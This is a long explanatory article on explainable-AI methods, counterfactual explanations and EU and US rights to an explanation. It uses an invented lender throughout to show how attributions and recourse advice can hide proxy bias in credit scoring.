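Income still contributes −0.20, since it is unrelated to the other two, and the total is again 0.20. But a rejected applicant from group A with the same income, address and score would get −0.195 for district and +0.045 for group. The conditional version therefore gives different explanations to two people whom the lender treats identically.

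Both versions are correct, but they measure different things. The marginal version measures how the lender's calculation uses each input. Changing the group on this applicant's file would leave the score at 0.2, so group gets zero. The conditional version measures how knowing each fact changes the score one would expect. Knowing that an applicant belongs to B is a reason to expect a lower score, so group gets a share. An applicant who wants to know what the lender did with the file needs the marginal version. The conditional version suits someone who wants to know what group membership predicts, although comparing the groups' mean scores is easier.

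Researchers disagree about which version should be called SHAP. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional expectations, then assume that inputs are independent to simplify the calculation, which in practice yields the marginal version. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that this approximation is the right definition and that later attempts to "improve" SHAP by making it truly conditional are a mistake. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) states that the two value functions agree only when inputs are independent. The lender's income and district are independent, so the two versions differed only when the analyst added group.

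*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) objects that the marginal version ignores how inputs cause one another, and proposes building those causal links into the value function. If belonging to group B keeps people out of district 1, for example because landlords there turn them away, this approach gives group the same −0.045 as the conditional version. The number would then measure an effect of group membership, not just a correlation. However, the analyst has to supply the causal links, because the lender's records do not contain them.

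Janzing and colleagues seem to have the better argument about how to describe what a model does, since the conditional version gives credit to an input that the lender's formula doesn't use. But the marginal version is misleading when people read it as a test of fairness.

### What a zero for the protected attribute shows

Under the marginal version, group contributes zero for all 1,000 applicants, matching its flat partial dependence, but the 30-point gap still arises through district. The conditional version's −0.045 can mislead in the other direction, because a reader could take it as evidence that the lender uses group.

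Jain and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that biased models have biased explanations. They treat demographic parity as equivalent to a negligible SHAP value for the protected attribute. In their imitation of COMPAS, they measured race's average contribution and also compared its contributions for Black and White defendants who had the same actual outcome. For this comparison they used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of values has to move to match another. The distance was 0.100 among people who did not reoffend, compared with 0.012 after shuffling, and 0.110 among those who did, compared with 0.010 after shuffling.

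Whether this test would catch the invented lender depends on whether the tester has the addresses. Without them, group contributes +0.09 for everyone in A and −0.09 for everyone in B in the tester's surrogate, so the test finds discrimination. With them, group contributes nothing, and the lender passes. A clear positive result therefore shows that scores differ between groups in a way the other recorded inputs do not account for, but a negative result is little evidence that there is no discrimination.

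### Splitting a group gap among the inputs

Attributions are more useful when the analyst stops looking at the protected attribute's own number and compares the other inputs' numbers between groups. SHAP values add up to the score, so their group averages add up to the group's average score. For the lender, the marginal version gives:

| Input | Mean contribution in A | Mean contribution in B | Difference |
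|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| District | +0.09 | −0.09 | 0.18 |
| Group | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 0.18 is the whole gap between the groups' mean scores, and all of it comes from district. The analyst needs to know each applicant's group to calculate the averages, but group does not have to be an input to the model.

The result depends on which version of SHAP the analyst uses and on whether it explains scores or decisions. Conditional SHAP, with group included, would assign 0.09 of the score gap to district and 0.09 to group, which obscures where the lender could intervene. Marginal SHAP applied to the approvals gives district a contribution of +0.15 in A and −0.15 in B, which accounts for the full 30-point gap in outcomes. If the lender raised its threshold to 0.55, the approval gap would disappear and so would district's share of it, but the decomposition of scores would still assign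 0.18 to district. Decomposing the decisions is therefore better for studying who gets a loan.

The SHAP software's own documentation includes a test of the idea, SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*. It simulates 10,000 borrowers, about half of them women, and trains boosted trees to predict default from job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments. In the simulation, true defaults have nothing to do with sex, so any gap in predicted risk must come from an error. The simulation then adds errors, most of them one at a time:

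| Error in the data | Gap in predicted risk | Inputs that account for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | None significant | None |
| Women's income under-reported | Women higher | Reported income |
| Women's late payments under-reported | Women lower | Late payments |
| Women's defaults under-reported | None significant | None |
| Women's defaults under-reported, and a shopping score correlated with sex added as an input | Women lower | Shopping score |
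| As above, with women's job history also under-reported | None measurable | Shopping score and job history, in opposite directions |

The last row is the best argument for the method, because the decomposition shows both errors. An auditor who looked only at the overall gap would miss them, even though women who do not shop at the brand would be getting worse credit scores than they should.

In the fourth row, the training data don't record some of the women's defaults, but neither the gap nor the decomposition reveals this error because no input lets the model tell women from men. In the fifth row, the decomposition attributes the gap to the shopping score, even though the score was measured correctly. To find the real cause, the documentation suggests adding sex as an input for diagnosis only. The shopping score's share of the gap then moves to sex, while job history's share stays the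 same, which shows that the shopping score's share came from an error in the labels and job history's from an error in the input itself.

The simulated model provides favourable conditions because it has few inputs and each tree uses only one, so there are no interactions between inputs to divide up. The documentation acknowledges a further limit that would remain in any model. Reported income would account for a gap in the same way whether women really earned less or their incomes were recorded wrongly.

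For analysts who have records of past decisions but cannot run the model on altered inputs, *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (2022) proposes measuring the information about the protected attribute that a decision and an input share. At the lender, approvals and addresses both carry information about an applicant's group. Income carries none, so the method would assign it no share of the disparity.

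### Anchors

An *anchor* is a rule that is enough to settle the model's decision, almost regardless of the other inputs. A rule's *precision* is how often cases that satisfy it get the same decision as the case being explained, and its *coverage* is the share of all cases that satisfy it. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) looks for the rule with the most coverage among those with a precision of at least 0.95. The search starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. At each step it keeps the ten best candidates, sampling more cases until it can identify the most precise ones with 95% confidence.

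For the rejected applicant, the anchor is "no steady income and outside district 1". It has 100% precision and 25% coverage. Neither condition is enough alone, since the lender rejects only half of the people without steady income and half of those outside district 1. Calculating coverage separately for each group makes the rule a useful sign of bias. It covers 40% of B and 10% of A, and this 30-point difference equals the gap in outcomes between the two groups.

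Approved applicants may learn less. For an applicant who has a steady income and lives in district 1, "steady income" and "lives in district 1" are each a perfect anchor with 50% coverage. The software can return either one, and if it returns "steady income", the explanation omits district.

Requiring higher precision produces longer rules that have fewer exceptions but fit fewer people. The required precision can also determine whether a protected attribute appears in a rule. Suppose the analyst includes group as a feature and requires a precision of at least 75%. The lender rejects 200 of the 250 people who are in B and have no steady income, so the rule "from B and no steady income" has a precision of 80% and the same 25% coverage as the true rule. This calculation uses people who actually satisfy the rule. If the software instead fixes the rule's conditions and takes addresses from all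 applicants, the precision falls to 50%, which is below the requirement. The conditional and marginal versions of SHAP differ in the same way.

In one dataset of released prisoners, Ribeiro and colleagues found that the model predicted rearrest for unmarried Black men with one to five prior offences whose crime was not against property. They concluded that using the model for bail decisions would be unfair. Race is easier to notice in an anchor than in a list of coefficients, but the anchors for that dataset covered few cases, on average 4.8% for a boosted-tree model and 1.1% for a neural network. Close to the boundary between two decisions, an anchor may have to include almost every detail of the case. For example, a model gave one man a 0.57 probability of earning over $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction had nine conditions, including being White and male. Almost any change reverses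 a decision that close, so finding race in its anchor does not show that race matters much in general.

### Gradient methods

For neural networks, analysts often use the *gradient*, which is how fast the output changes as each input changes slightly. The gradient of the lender's score is 0.4 for income and 0.3 for district, for everybody. *Gradient × input* multiplies these by the applicant's own values, and since the rejected applicant has zeros for both inputs, it gives zero to each. *Integrated gradients* adds up the gradient along a path from a chosen baseline x′ to the applicant's inputs x:

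φⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The baseline is the main setting. If it is the average applicant, the results are −0.20 and −0.15, as in marginal SHAP. If it is someone with steady income in district 1, they are −0.40 and −0.30. If it is all zeros, the method finds that nothing contributed to the rejection. *SmoothGrad* averages the gradient over copies of the input with random noise added, so its result depends on the amount of noise. None of these methods suits decision trees or yes-or-no decisions, because the output changes in jumps and the gradient is zero almost everywhere else.

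### How often the methods disagree

The rejected applicant now has several explanations, none of which contains a mistake in the arithmetic:

| Method | Income | District | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, score | −0.40 | −0.30 | 0 |
| SHAP, score, marginal | −0.20 | −0.15 | 0 |
| SHAP, score, conditional | −0.20 | −0.105 | −0.045 |
| SHAP, decision, marginal | −0.375 | −0.375 | 0 |
| Gradient, score | +0.40 | +0.30 | 0 |
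| Gradient × input, score | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how common such disagreement is in practice. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Nearly all the interviewees thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, since the methods use different scales. They cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one counted for or against the outcome. By those standards, LIME and marginal SHAP agree completely about the rejected applicant, while the plain gradient puts the inputs in the same order but gives them opposite signs.

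Krishna and colleagues turned these standards into six measures and applied them to six methods. On a neural network trained to predict COMPAS risk categories from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning that inputs near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. On a classifier of news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole patches, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. A shortage of samples cannot explain much of the disagreement, because the researchers used either enough samples that adding more barely changed the explanations or far more than earlier work recommended.

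The researchers then showed 25 people, mostly users of such methods, pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on. The participants chose SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient × input in 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition is risky when the concern is bias, because people will tend to discard an explanation that points to race, whether or not it is right. One participant noticed that gradient × input gave weight only to age and race, and suggested that this "could be a sign of a biased underlying data distribution". The method may have been wrong, since it gives a score of zero to any input whose value is zero.

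*GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreement between methods to differences in how they divide up the effects of interactions between inputs and how they treat correlated inputs. It proposes splitting the data into regions where interactions and correlations matter less, then explaining each region separately. For the changed lender, splitting by income would leave one simple effect of district in each group, because district helped people with steady income and hurt everyone else. Different settings can cause disagreement even within a single method. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, stresses that the choice of baseline can strongly affect the result.

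Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct. They want studies to report the value function, baseline and sampling along with the numbers. Their conclusion fits the invented lender, where each row of the table is accurate in some respect. With a complex model, it is harder to tell whether explanations conflict because they rest on different assumptions or because one is a poor approximation. Even an exact attribution may be of little use for such a model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proves that SHAP values and anchors need not narrow down how a decision tree of unlimited depth treats other cases.

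Even if the methods agreed better, explanations could still depend on the choice of model, because several models may make the same predictions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares such models and traces the differences in their attributions to the type of model. The invented lender shows that attributions can also differ between models of the same type. If the seven inputs that always match district share district's weight of 0.3 equally, marginal SHAP gives the rejected applicant seven contributions of about −0.02, which a short list of main reasons might leave out. If the nearest branch carries the whole 0.3, SHAP gives a single −0.15 for the branch, though every score and decision is the same. The decomposition of the group gap has the same weakness, but an analyst who knows to add up the seven inputs' shares gets 0.18 either way.

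## Telling a rejected person what would have changed the decision

Rejected applicants usually want to know what would have been enough for approval. They can learn this from a counterfactual explanation, but not from an attribution such as −0.20 for income. They can then use the counterfactual for *recourse*, which means taking steps to get a better decision next time, or to *contest* the decision the lender made. The difference matters for bias because seeking recourse, unlike contesting a decision, means accepting the system as it is.

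### Finding the smallest change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned the idea into an optimisation problem. Given a person's inputs x, a model f and a desired output y′, the method looks for altered inputs x′ that minimise

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term measures how far the new output is from the desired one, and the second measures how far the altered inputs are from the real ones. The search raises the weight λ until the output is close enough to y′. Since a year of age and a euro of income are not comparable, the distance d divides the change in each input by the amount that input typically varies between people:

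d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of people's values for input k from the median value.

Half of the invented lender's applicants have steady income and half live in district 1, so changing either input counts as the same distance. If the target is the approval threshold of 0.45, the squared term slightly favours changing the address to district 1, because that gives a score of 0.5, which is closer to 0.45 than the 0.6 that steady income gives. A method that only requires approval would rank the two changes equally.

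Few people can move house to get a loan, so developers restrict the search. They may require small changes to only a few inputs, as Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, explain, and they may exclude inputs that a person cannot meaningfully change. The problem then becomes:

minimise cost(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ 0.45 and x′ ∈ A(x)

Here A(x) is the set of situations that a person who starts from x could realistically reach. If the lender treats the address as fixed, every rejected applicant gets the same explanation: "If you had a steady income, we would have approved your loan." The lender sends it to 10% of group A and 40% of group B. The explanation is true and may be useful, but it leaves out the applicant's district, which is the source of the whole 30-point gap.

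The restriction has a good rationale. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, describe recourse as changing both the decision and the outcome it is meant to predict, so that the lender approves the loan and the borrower then repays it. Moving to district 1 would raise the score without necessarily making repayment more likely. The restriction therefore improves the advice, but it also removes the evidence of bias.

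Even sensible advice can fail, because inputs affect one another. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and an applicant in district 1 has no steady income and a score of 0.5. A steady job would raise the score to 0.9. But if the only job on offer means leaving district 1, the score rises to just 0.6 and the lender rejects the applicant again. Huang and Grote describe research on finding the easiest *action*, taking into account its effects on other inputs. This requires a causal model of how the inputs influence each other, which few lenders have.

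The advice can also go out of date. If the lender raises its threshold from 0.45 to 0.7 while a rejected applicant outside district 1 is looking for work, the steady income the lender asked for will no longer be enough.

### Unequal costs of recourse

One way to look for bias in recourse is to compare the effort it takes in each group, usually by averaging the effort of the easiest feasible change over the group's rejected members. For the invented lender, this average is the same in both groups, because every rejected person needs the same change. The groups differ when the average is taken over all their members. If obtaining steady income takes 1 unit of effort, the average is 0.1 in A and 0.4 in B.

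A change that looks the same in the data may also take more effort for members of one group. If employers discriminate against B, its members could take twice as long to find steady work, and the lender's records would not show it. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (von Kügelgen et al., 2022) therefore proposes comparing the effort a person needs to get a different decision with the effort the same person would have needed as a member of the other group. This again requires a causal model, since group membership may have affected the person's other inputs.

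Some people may have no recourse at all. At a threshold of 0.7, the invented lender approves only people who have steady income and live in district 1:

| Rejected applicants | Number in A | Number in B | Feasible change that leads to approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| In district 1, no steady income | 200 | 50 | Steady income |
| Outside district 1, steady income | 50 | 200 | None |
| Outside district 1, no steady income | 50 | 200 | None |

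A third of the rejected people in A cannot get a loan without moving, compared with 89% of those in B. This version of the bias is easier to notice from a single case. If a lender tells an applicant who already has steady income that no feasible change would help, the applicant has reason to ask what else affected the decision. The applicant would learn less from a lender that says nothing when it finds no such change.

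A developer may have trained a model to pass audits that compare how much rejected people in different groups would have to change to get a favourable decision. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, built such models for loan and violent crime data. The required changes looked similar in size across groups, but slightly altering the inputs let the search for such changes find ones up to 20 times smaller for certain subgroups. Someone who knew the alteration could offer the favoured group an easy route to approval that an audit of ordinary cases would miss.

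### European rights to an explanation

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, its significance and its likely consequences. For years, lawyers disagreed about whether this right includes an explanation of the individual decision. The EU Court of Justice largely settled the question on 27 February 2025 in Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment.

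The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach that result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is very close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see.

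The judgment refers to the data used, not just the data a person can change. The invented lender uses both income and address, so a letter about income alone probably would not satisfy the court. Some earlier national rulings required less. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) cites an Amsterdam appeal court that required only the aggregate weights that apply to all cases, which is hard to reconcile with the 2025 judgment.

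Article 18(8) of Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit, which EU countries must apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers more specific rights. If an assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can demand a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also give the lender their own view and ask it to review the assessment and the decision. These rights apply even if a person makes the final decision. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only those based solely on automated processing, although the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

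Article 18(3) may be more useful against a proxy. It requires lenders to base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. A home district does not seem to be any of these. An applicant who learned that the invented lender used one could object without any statistics about groups, but they would not learn this from the recourse letter.

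Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a third right, to clear and meaningful explanations of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. A person can ask for these when an organisation bases the decision on the output of a system that the Act lists as high-risk, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud, according to *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) by the leasing industry body Leaseurope.

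Górski concludes that Article 86 doesn't apply to credit scoring, because its third paragraph makes an exception for rights provided by other EU law and the consumer credit directive already provides a right to explanation. This seems too broad, because the exception applies only to the extent that other EU law provides the right, and the directive doesn't cover mortgages, for example. The GDPR may cover some of the cases the directive leaves out.

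### Did the 2026 omnibus delay Article 86?

In July 2026, the EU's "Digital Omnibus on AI" (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*) amended the AI Act and postponed many of its rules on high-risk systems, but not Article 86. The amended Act's *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. For the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, those sections now apply from 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, describes the same sections as postponed. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has applied since August 2026.

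It is less clear how much the right will help people before December 2027. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), which classifies the Annex III systems as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. A lender could therefore argue that no credit scoring system is legally high-risk yet. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that lawmakers would have said so if they had wanted to delay the right. The omnibus also postponed the duty in Article 26(11) to tell people that an organisation is using a high-risk system in decisions about them. Some people may therefore have a right to an explanation but not know that a system was used.

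Article 86 does not prescribe a method of explanation. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, read it as calling for a short, stable account of the individual decision that includes every input that made a difference and no others. They do not think it requires the model's full rationale. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5. For including all the relevant inputs, SHAP received a 5 and DiCE, a program that generates several different counterfactuals, received a 3. DiCE also got the lowest mark for stability, because its answers can change from one run to the next.

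These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, informed by earlier studies, rather than test results. Still, the point about omissions applies to the invented lender. A recourse letter that mentions only income would fail their criterion, while a list of SHAP values would include both inputs.

### American rejection notices

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally requires lenders to notify applicants of their decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. A lender that rejects an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. It cannot cite only its internal standards or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score.

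The regulation's official commentary also says that a lender using a scoring system may give only reasons based on factors the system scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant would be puzzled by its connection with creditworthiness. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to be helpful.

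American applicants therefore have a right to reasons but not to advice, so a lender cannot omit the address just because people can't easily change it. The commentary accepts two ways of choosing the main reasons, which give different results for the invented lender. One compares each part of the applicant's score with the average for all applicants. The shortfall is 0.20 for income and 0.15 for district, as in marginal SHAP, so the notice would probably list both. The other compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the threshold. If these are the 250 people with a score of 0.5, who live in district 1 but have no steady income, the shortfall is 0 for income and 0.30 for district, so the address is the only reason. The same rejection could produce an American notice that names only the address and a recourse letter that names only income.

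In 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued circulars confirming that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons, however complex their models are. Circulars are non-binding guidance, and in May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents. The duty comes from the regulation, and the official commentary spells it out, so it does not depend on the circulars. The July 2026 rule that removed disparate impact from Regulation B left this duty in place.

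A notice that names the address gives the applicant something to investigate, but it does not have to reveal that the address is a proxy.

### Why an explanation may not overturn a decision

People often defend these rights by saying that an explanation lets someone contest a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the standard methods are much better suited to recourse than to contesting a decision. Suppose a lender wants to approve everyone whose chance of repaying is above a limit τ, and let p(x) be the true chance for people with inputs x. On their account, a rejection is wrong by the lender's own standard if p(x) > τ. That can happen because the model estimates p badly or because the lender has the wrong inputs for that person. To get the decision reversed, the applicant needs evidence about their own chance of repaying, but explanation methods describe how the model responds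 to changes in its inputs.

An explanation can still clash with common sense. Suppose a rejected applicant learns that the lender would have approved them at an address in district 1, and believes that two people who differ only in address should get the same decision. If that belief is right, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it might be the approval in district 1 rather than the rejection outside it.

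Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a conflict shows only that some decision near the applicant's case is wrong. The same is true of an anchor that contradicts a good reason for approval. LIME provides even weaker evidence. If it shows that asking for a larger loan improves an applicant's chances, the model's estimate is probably wrong somewhere nearby, but the error may not affect any decision. These results assume that the applicant's intuition is correct, and most models make some errors of this kind anyway.

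They propose three other kinds of evidence. The first is disagreement between equally good models. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random starting point, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about a particular person. Suppose a lender trains 100 such models and 30 of them would approve the applicant. Whichever decision is right, at least 30% of the models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least that chance of being wrong:

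P(wrong) ≥ min(share that approve, share that reject)

This helps show that a decision was arbitrary. But the smaller share is never more than half, so disagreement alone cannot prove that a rejection was more likely wrong than right.

An applicant can also show that the lender's data are wrong. To make this possible, Freiesleben and colleagues recommend giving people their own records and *what-if access*, which lets them run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs. If the correct inputs lead to approval, a lender that trusts its model can hardly defend the rejection. Finally, the applicant can submit relevant facts that the model never considered, much as a student accused of cheating might produce earlier drafts of an essay. This is harder because the lender usually has no model for weighing new facts, so the two sides end up negotiating.

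All of this helps people whom a lender has misjudged as individuals, but it does much less about bias. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave ethical objections aside. If the invented lender trained 100 models on the same records and every one relied on district, the models might never disagree about whom to reject. A rejected applicant from group B whose address is correct has no error to report. Evidence of substantial savings might persuade the lender to approve that person's loan, but the other 199 rejected people in B would still face the same formula.

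### What counterfactuals can still do

Huang and Grote are somewhat more positive about counterfactuals, partly because they expect less of an explanation. Freiesleben and colleagues want evidence that justifies reversing a decision, while Huang and Grote want enough evidence of a possible error to trigger a review. A counterfactual such as "if you were white, you would have been offered an interview" easily meets the lower standard and might even be enough to reverse the decision.

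People rarely receive the counterfactual they need. Recourse depends on inputs people can change, whereas discrimination usually involves characteristics they can't, such as race or age, so a search designed for one tends to exclude the counterfactuals needed for the other. Huang and Grote argue that applicants should be able to rely on any true counterfactual about an impermissible input, even if a smaller change to some other input would also have reversed the decision. Under this rule, a rejected applicant could cite "with an address in district 1, we would have approved your loan" if they could show that district is not a legitimate reason.

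That last step is difficult. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an American job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers turned down after personality tests. Even if a better result would have got him an interview, he still had to show that his condition explained his result and did not affect his ability to do the job. Similarly, the lender's applicant would have to show that an applicant's district stands in for their group. Showing this takes data about where other people live, which a counterfactual about one person's file does not contain.

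Ruling out discrimination also requires testing combinations of characteristics, because a model might reject a Black woman and approve her only if both her race and her sex were changed. The number of combinations grows quickly, from seven with three yes-or-no characteristics to 1,023 with ten. A company that chooses which counterfactuals to send can pick harmless ones, a practice known as *explanation hacking*. The invented lender could do this without making a false statement, by always writing about income.

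Counterfactuals are also a poor way to find ordinary mistakes. If a bank has recorded an applicant's debts incorrectly, the applicant might notice from a counterfactual about debt but not from one about savings. Showing applicants their records is simpler and lets them see the mistake directly.

Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people ask a limited number of questions of their own, with help from case workers who know the law and the model. The number is limited because enough answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. At the invented lender, a rejected applicant could work out both weights by asking for just two more scores, each with a different input changed. A model with hundreds of inputs would be much harder to reconstruct, but applicants would also have many more inputs to ask about. Case workers would help most with choosing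 among them, since Behm might never have thought to ask about the personality test.

### A right to test the system

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) turns the idea of letting people ask their own questions into a detailed legal proposal. A person who receives an adverse decision could ask within 30 days for access to the version of the system that made it, then submit up to 50 altered versions of their own case. The system would return scores but not its internal workings. If a change that should be irrelevant turned a rejection into an approval, the person could appeal, and the organisation would have to justify the difference. This resembles a paired-input test, except that the affected person chooses what to change.

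People have already run such tests informally. In 2023, the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle an age discrimination case brought by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. According to the complaint, the company rejected an applicant who gave her real date of birth, then offered her an interview when she applied again with a later date of birth and an otherwise identical application.

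To support the proposal, Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. In the cases that had ended, people with at least some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, compared with 1 of 11 for people without access. Among those with access, the quality of the explanation made almost no difference, and the success rate was 94% both with detailed explanations and with none.

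The contrast is much less informative than it looks, and Stewart says it almost certainly reflects selection. Lawyers seldom take cases they cannot prove, and plaintiffs with strong cases are more likely to obtain evidence. The coding adds to the problem because, in borderline cases, Stewart counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, which those with strong cases can do more often. One person coded all the cases, and the paper's tables give different counts of the cases without access that had ended. The data fit the view that explanations alone rarely win disputes, but they don't show that a right to test the system would change the results.

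Like any paired-input test, the proposed right would help the invented lender's applicants only if they thought to change the address. Even then, the resulting approval would be grounds for appeal only if a regulator had said that an address should make no difference. Stewart wants regulators to define such categories in advance, but the examples are mostly changes to things like wording and names. An address is more contentious, because a lender may claim that it helps predict repayment.

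The test would also give the same result for a rejected person from group A, so someone still has to compare the two groups to show that the rule disadvantages B. Stewart wants evidence to allow, among other things, comparison with similar cases or aggregate patterns. For proxy bias, this seems at least as important as testing. An applicant who knew that changing the address reverses the decision, and that the lender rejects 40% of B but only 10% of A, would have a much stronger complaint than someone who knew only one of these facts. A lender could also make the system behave differently during tests, so Stewart proposes unannounced audits and penalties.

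### Asking for a justification instead

Górski thinks organisations should have to give a borrower a *justification*, meaning the relevant facts and rules and an argument that connects them to the decision. Technical explanations instead describe how a model reached its output. People do not expect a judge to explain a ruling by describing how their neurons fired, and Górski thinks a list of model weights is about as helpful to a borrower. European data protection guidelines already ask organisations to explain why the kinds of data they use are relevant.

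This would require the invented lender to justify using an applicant's address in a credit decision at all. Applicants would no longer have to discover that district is a proxy and argue that it is illegitimate. If the lender's only justification were that people in district 1 repay more often, a regulator could ask for the evidence and check whether the lender could predict repayment as well without district.

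The justification may have little to do with the model. Górski accepts that people often defend a decision with reasons other than those that led to it, and the invented lender could write a persuasive letter about steady income without mentioning district. At Earnest, staff could already choose a believable reason from a menu that left out an input the models used. A duty to justify decisions would help against bias only if it covered every input that affected the decision, including those the applicant cannot change.

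## Fitting an explanation to its reader

Górski's proposal concerns the explanations a lender owes its borrowers, but the lender's staff and auditors need explanations too. Each group has a different task, so the lender has to decide what to leave out of each version. These omissions can remove the evidence of a bias even if every version is true.

### What each reader has to do

*TED* (Hind, Wei and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes four groups of readers. People who make decisions with a system's help, such as loan officers, want to know whether to trust a recommendation. They know the terms of their field but have little patience for complexity. People affected by a decision want to know, in simple language, whether the system treated them fairly and what they could change. Regulators want to check that the whole process is fair, and developers want to find faults. Domain experts, such as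 a bank's credit risk specialists, have another task, comparing the model's behaviour with what they know about borrowers.

These tasks suggest different methods and forms:

| Reader | Task | Method | Detail and form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Find and correct faults | Attributions, partial dependence, results by group | All inputs, in tables and charts |
| Domain expert | Check the model against knowledge of the field | A curve or rule for each input | All important inputs, in the field's terms |
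| Loan officer | Accept or question a decision, advise the customer | Attributions or an anchor for one case, what-if tests | A few reasons on a screen |
| Customer | Correct, improve or contest | Main reasons and a counterfactual | A short letter in plain words |
| Auditor | Check legality and fairness | Outcome gap, global explanation, paired-input tests | A report, with the data behind it |

Customers have the most personal interest in whether the system is fair, but they usually get the shortest explanation, and one that covers only their own case.

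One way to avoid such mismatches is to start from what readers will do with an explanation. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed 14 people who use AI in education and medicine, and linked 12 kinds of information to 60 actions. A lender could draw up a similar list that includes challenging a proxy, and ask what information a customer would need to do that.

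For years, explanations went mostly to developers. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*. About 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools, and the rest described how their organisations used them. Developers were the most common readers, and they mainly used local explanations to debug models before release. At one organisation, loan officers received lists of important inputs. Nobody reported using global explanations in a deployed system.

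The organisations had practical reasons for not showing explanations to customers. For example, realistic counterfactuals were hard to compute quickly, and explanations could expose private data. The organisations also treated experts' judgement as the standard for a good explanation, and some had an expert check explanations before users saw them. This check catches nonsensical explanations, but an expert who considers district an ordinary credit factor would approve an explanation that cites it. The interviews predate the language models that now make it cheap to write to every customer individually, so they are best read as a record of past practice.

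### From the task to the text

The reader's task determines how much detail is useful. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a partly self-driving car that does not slow down for a cyclist. An engineer investigating the failure needs a detailed record of how the car's systems reached their decisions. The driver, who has to take over, only needs to know that the car has not recognised the cyclist.

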